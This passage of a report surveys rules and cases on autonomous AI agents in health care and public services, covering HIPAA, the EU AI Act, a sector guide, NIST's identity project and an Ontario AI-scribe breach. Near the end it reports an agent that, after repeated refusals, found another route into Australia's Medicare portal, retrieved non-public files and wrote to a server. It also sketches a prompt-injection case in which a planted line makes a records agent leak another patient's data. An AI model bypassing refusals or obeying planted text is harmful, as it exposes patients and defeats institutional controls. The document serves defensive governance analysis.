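Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, considers the HIPAA Security Rule general enough to cover agents, but found no published regulatory guidance on the particular risks of autonomous agents in health care. The health department proposed extensive changes to the rule on 6 January 2025. It has since moved the projected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026) and now lists the project as a "long-term action" (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected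 for July 2027*, 2026). Such dates are planning estimates (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026), and the existing rule applies in the meantime.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties on logging and human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. An amending regulation has set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026, *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*).

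These duties may not apply to some hospital agents. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and systems that triage emergency patients. It does not mention retrieving a medication list. A pharmacy agent that recommends doses might count as a medical device, while a records agent that only copies entries might not. The Act could therefore require logs from only some of the agents involved in a patient's discharge.

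Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a result. A clinical agent's log could therefore meet the wording of Article 12 without distinguishing the agent's actions from the doctor's, and the article does not explicitly require entries to be true.

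Article 14, on human oversight, requires a system's design to let people understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, to a degree that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It requires people to confirm individual results only in biometric identification. A hospital could comply by having a trained supervisor who can halt the records agent, even if nobody approves its individual requests.

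Flores Ceballos and colleagues want agents to meet requirements beyond those in the Act, because its drafters had comparatively static systems in mind. Their proposal applies to *regulatory sandboxes*, supervised test environments that every member state must have by 2 August 2027. Whenever an agent opened a clinical record, the log would link that access to a defined purpose, a nonhuman identity and a responsible human or organisational authority. In their example, an agent that coordinates care after discharge may read appointments, referrals and pending test results. If it opened an unrelated record, the hospital would review this as it would a clinician's unjustified access.

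The proposal would settle the ambiguity in HIPAA, because the agent would always have its own identity in the log. But under the words "or organisational", a hospital could name itself as the responsible party and leave out the doctor who made the request. The proposal also doesn't cover the agents in the middle of a delegation chain.

### The health sector's guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a US coalition that advises the government on threats to the health system. Its cybersecurity group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, insurers, drug companies and technology vendors. The council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (May 2026) has the most detailed rules for agents of any official or sector document discussed here. It uses "must" for baseline requirements, but according to its disclaimer, use of the guide "is not required". The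 rules bind a hospital's staff or vendors only if the hospital puts them into its policies or contracts.

Under the guide, the audit trail must attribute each action to both the AI system's identity and the human who authorised the system to operate. AI systems must not run under shared human accounts, change their own permissions or create new credentials. Logs must resist tampering and contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened, including the data an agent accessed and the goal that triggered the action.

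The person who authorised the records agent's operation could be the manager who approved its installation two years ago. A log entry naming that manager would arguably meet the guide's requirement to identify the authorising human, but it would not help an investigator find the doctor behind a particular request. A hospital that adopts the guide should therefore specify that the log names the principal for each task.

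| Source | Binding? | Requires a log? | Requires a true log? | Separates agent from person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly, through authentication | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Not explicitly | Not for clinical agents |
| Sector Council's guide | No | Yes | It requires tamper resistance, which doesn't stop false entries | Yes |
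| Sandbox proposal | No | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes |

The guide also says that hospitals must prevent privilege escalation, in which an agent with limited access reaches restricted data by calling an agent with broader access. Hospitals must also be able to interrupt an agent partway through a series of actions, hold its pending actions for review and preserve its state for investigators. Staff should rehearse these steps at least once a year. The guide warns that halting an agent must not itself harm a patient.

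A separate rule lists actions that need human approval, including changing the medical record, submitting orders, contacting patients, submitting bills and reading records beyond the immediate clinical context. Agents in the highest risk tier need approval for each such action, while those in the medium tier may carry out routine actions that staff have approved in advance. The guide has no data on how well people make these decisions, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest that people would approve many bad requests.

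The guide treats what an agent can do as separate from how independently it decides. A system that only advises clinicians but can call tools may be more dangerous than a more independent system that cannot call them. Reviewing an agent's work afterwards does not lower its autonomy rating. For example, an agent that submits insurance requests by itself counts as at least partly autonomous, because it acts before anyone reviews them.

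### NIST's project

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues is less authoritative than the sector guide because it consists mainly of questions. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the draft in February 2026 to help plan a demonstration project, and accepted comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

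The identity company Spruce Systems (2026) wants each agent to receive its identity and permissions from the environment in which it runs. That would suit the workload identities in the IETF draft, but Spruce sells identity technology and so may have a commercial interest in this approach.

NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence"). NCCoE is still deciding on the project's scope and has not published the practice guide planned as the final product.

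NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on the comments, describes what organisations are doing in the meantime. People commonly give agents their own passwords, and many run them on their own computers under their own accounts. The post also warns about *elicitation*, an MCP feature that requests more information from the user during a task. Such a request could be for a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user even if nobody had intended to share an account.

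The planned project may be of limited help to hospitals at first. Booth and colleagues suggest demonstrating three uses: office work, security operations and software development. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later because an enterprise has more control over its own agents. Much of this would apply to the records agent, but the first phase would not cover requests from an unfamiliar organisation's agent.

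### A survey of health organisations

The best available figures on health organisations come from a survey by Imprivata, which sells identity and access products to hospitals. It covered 250 US leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 28% of the organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them, while 72% of the leaders said their organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval.

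The last figure covers organisations where this happened "at least sometimes", according to *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026). An organisation where one department once installed a transcription tool would therefore count the same as one where nobody ever asks for approval. The figure also combines agents with other AI tools, so it does not show how many unapproved agents can open patient records.

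*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, gives more of the results. Agents in clinical workflows ran under delegated clinician identity in 35% of organisations, under a mixture of delegated identities and service accounts in 46%, and under service accounts alone in 16%. Brinsa takes the delegated identities to be doctors' logins, but "delegated" could also describe a token that names both the doctor and the agent, which would be good practice. A log can separate the agent's actions from the doctor's only if the agent is identified too, and the reported figures don't show whether it was.

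Brinsa reports that 86% of the leaders believed they could fully control and govern their agents' actions, though only 17% thought existing approaches to identity would work without adaptation. These are the respondents' opinions, and nobody tested their systems. Brinsa also notes that the survey's published method omits how the researchers recruited respondents and how many declined. The vendor has an interest in the findings, so they are best read as evidence that unapproved use is common, not as precise percentages.

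### The uninvited note-taker

An unapproved AI scribe tool led to a privacy breach at a hospital in Ontario, Canada. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes what the hospital reported.

A doctor left the hospital in June 2023. Against hospital policy, he had used his personal email address for a group that met online to discuss liver patients. The organiser did not remove him from the invitation when he left. In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on his own device. The tool found the meeting link in his personal calendar, joined the meeting on 23 September and recorded it without notice. The doctors discussed seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment. The tool then emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript.

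The link worked like a bearer token, giving access to whoever held it. The doctor's reason for attending had ended 15 months earlier, but nobody had withdrawn his access. The hospital learned of the recording from the tool's email. If the tool had sent its summary only to the account holder, the staff might never have known.

Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office found this insufficient because the hospital, as custodian of the information, should have sent its own request to the company.

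The hospital responded with new training, revised policies and a firewall that blocks such tools on its premises. The firewall would probably not have prevented this breach, because the tool belonged to someone who no longer worked there. The commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby, a more direct check in which the host must admit each participant. It also told the hospital to audit whether departing staff lose all their access, including calendar invitations.

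The note-taker could only record and send email, and it made no requests to other agents. The case is still useful because a regulator held the hospital responsible for containing the breach, even though the hospital had neither approved the tool nor controlled the account.

### Nine agents at a health technology company

Maiti describes a fleet of nine agents at a company whose subsidiaries serve hospital networks. Maiti is vice-president of trust at Commure, a health technology company, and also runs a security firm, so this is an insider's account. The agents could run commands, read and write files and call outside services. The services given as examples are mostly for software development and messaging, and the paper reports no clinical tasks or patient outcomes.

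An automated audit on 11 March 2026 produced four serious findings:

1. One agent's startup file contained 12 credentials, including keys for a code repository and a model service.
2. The same agent's main configuration file, which held all its stored credentials, was readable by any program on the machine.
3. A second agent's configuration file had the same fault.
4. A third agent had a model service key in its startup file.

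The company fixed all four serious findings that day. Less serious ones, such as keys scattered across other files, remained open. All four serious findings came from this single audit, and the dated improvements to the machines run only from 3 February to 9 March, although Maiti presents the results as coming from a 90-day deployment.

Maiti recommends a design with four layers. A sandbox separates each agent from the machine it runs on. A proxy holds the credentials and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never has access to them. Network rules limit each agent to a list of approved destinations. Labels in the model's input mark which text is trusted information about the sender and which text might contain an attacker's instructions. Maiti calls the labels the most brittle layer, because they work only if the model follows them.

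The paper's summary describes this architecture as deployed, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". The company had added firewalls, network logging and written rules against prompt injection, but its machines still stored credentials in files. Maiti compares the finished design with the 11 case studies in *Agents of Chaos* and claims that it directly protects against nine attack patterns. This claim is based on the design, and Maiti does not report repeating the attacks against the fleet.

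The credential proxy stops an attacker who takes over an agent from stealing its keys, but the attacker can still send requests through the proxy. The proxy limits the rate, size and destination of requests, but those limits wouldn't stop a single request for the wrong patient's records.

The auditor was itself an AI agent, with remote access to all nine machines. It recorded its actions in a log that it could not alter or delete. Maiti acknowledges that the auditor was the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests either replacing it with an ordinary scanner or letting one system scan and another make repairs.

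### Public administration and payments

Public bodies have much the same guidance as hospitals. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint guidance on agents published by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and other national agencies. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* explains that it focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools and permissions. The guidance suggests considering whether a repetitive process could be reduced or eliminated, which may carry less risk than giving it to an agent.

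The AI Act applies more clearly to some public-sector agents than to the records agent. Annex III covers systems that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits, so from December 2027 many of those systems will need logs.

Public bodies also have to deal with agents they never deployed. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal was repeatedly refused before it found another way in, according to Brinsa. It retrieved non-public files and, by the agency's account, wrote records to an internal server. A rule requiring the agency to log its own agents under separate identities would not have covered this one. The agency needed to enforce the refusal on every route to the files.

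European payment law sets stricter rules on the accuracy of records. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, if a customer denies approving a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record that someone used the customer's login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The provider must generally refund an unauthorised payment, so a poor log can cost it money. For many electronic payments, the customer's approval must also be specific to the amount and the payee, much like the mandates that shopping agents use.

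Even these rules do not require a bank to record whether a person or an agent used the login. NIST's post notes that companies may be unable to tell which it was when a customer has shared a password. The bank's log could show the correct account, amount and payee but still attribute an agent's decision to the customer.

### When several organisations share a failure

Suppose a line planted in a referral letter leads the records agent, which a vendor built and runs, to put a second patient's medicines into the discharge summary. The hospital's coordinating agent forwards the summary, and the insurer's agent relies on it to refuse home nursing. The patient goes home without a nurse and falls. The error also harms the second patient's privacy.

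Under HIPAA, the hospital and the insurer each have their own security duties, as does the vendor if it is a business associate, so a regulator could pursue any of them for its own failings. If the disclosure counts as a reportable breach, the hospital must notify the second patient within 60 days of discovering it. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so the patient who fell would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

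According to the sector guide, liability for harm may fall on the health organisation, the vendor, the clinician or a combination. A hospital may be liable along with its doctor for buying a flawed system, and failing to monitor the system may count as negligence. The guide advises hospitals to agree in advance, by contract, what damages vendors are responsible for, and to check whether their cyber and malpractice insurance excludes AI. It does not analyse a case in which an insurer's AI agent also contributed to the harm.

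In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, an injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses. This would give the vendor good reason to produce the records agent's log. The directive covers makers and sellers of products, so claims about the hospital's care would still depend on national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

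To divide the loss fairly, the three organisations would have to establish which checks failed.

| Organisation | Check it could have made | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Did the records agent stay within the patient limit in its token? | The agent's requests and the rules in force |
| Hospital | Did the medication service compare patient numbers, and did a person approve the release? | The service's own log and the approval of that exact message |
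| Insurer | Did anyone check the summary before refusing the nursing? | A receipt for the summary and the record of the decision |

More than one check may have failed. It makes sense for the hospital to answer to its patients first, because it chose to connect the agents and allowed the summary to be sent out. The Ontario commissioner's office took a similar view of the hospital's duty to contain the breach. The hospital could then seek compensation from the vendor or the insurer. It would be unreasonable to make patients work out which agent was at fault, since they can't see the logs.

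The vendor may not know every AI component its product relies on either. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that health organisations often can't see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors and open-source software. The vendor's agent might pass part of its work to another company's agent that the hospital has never heard of. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that compromised behaviour in one component can spread to others.

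Contracts can close some of these gaps before an incident. They can require each party to name its subcontractors, use a shared transaction number, report an incident within a fixed time and stop an agent at another party's request. They should also set a common period for keeping logs. If the insurer deletes its logs after six months and a patient makes a claim a year later, the hospital may be able to prove what it sent but not what the insurer's agent did with it.
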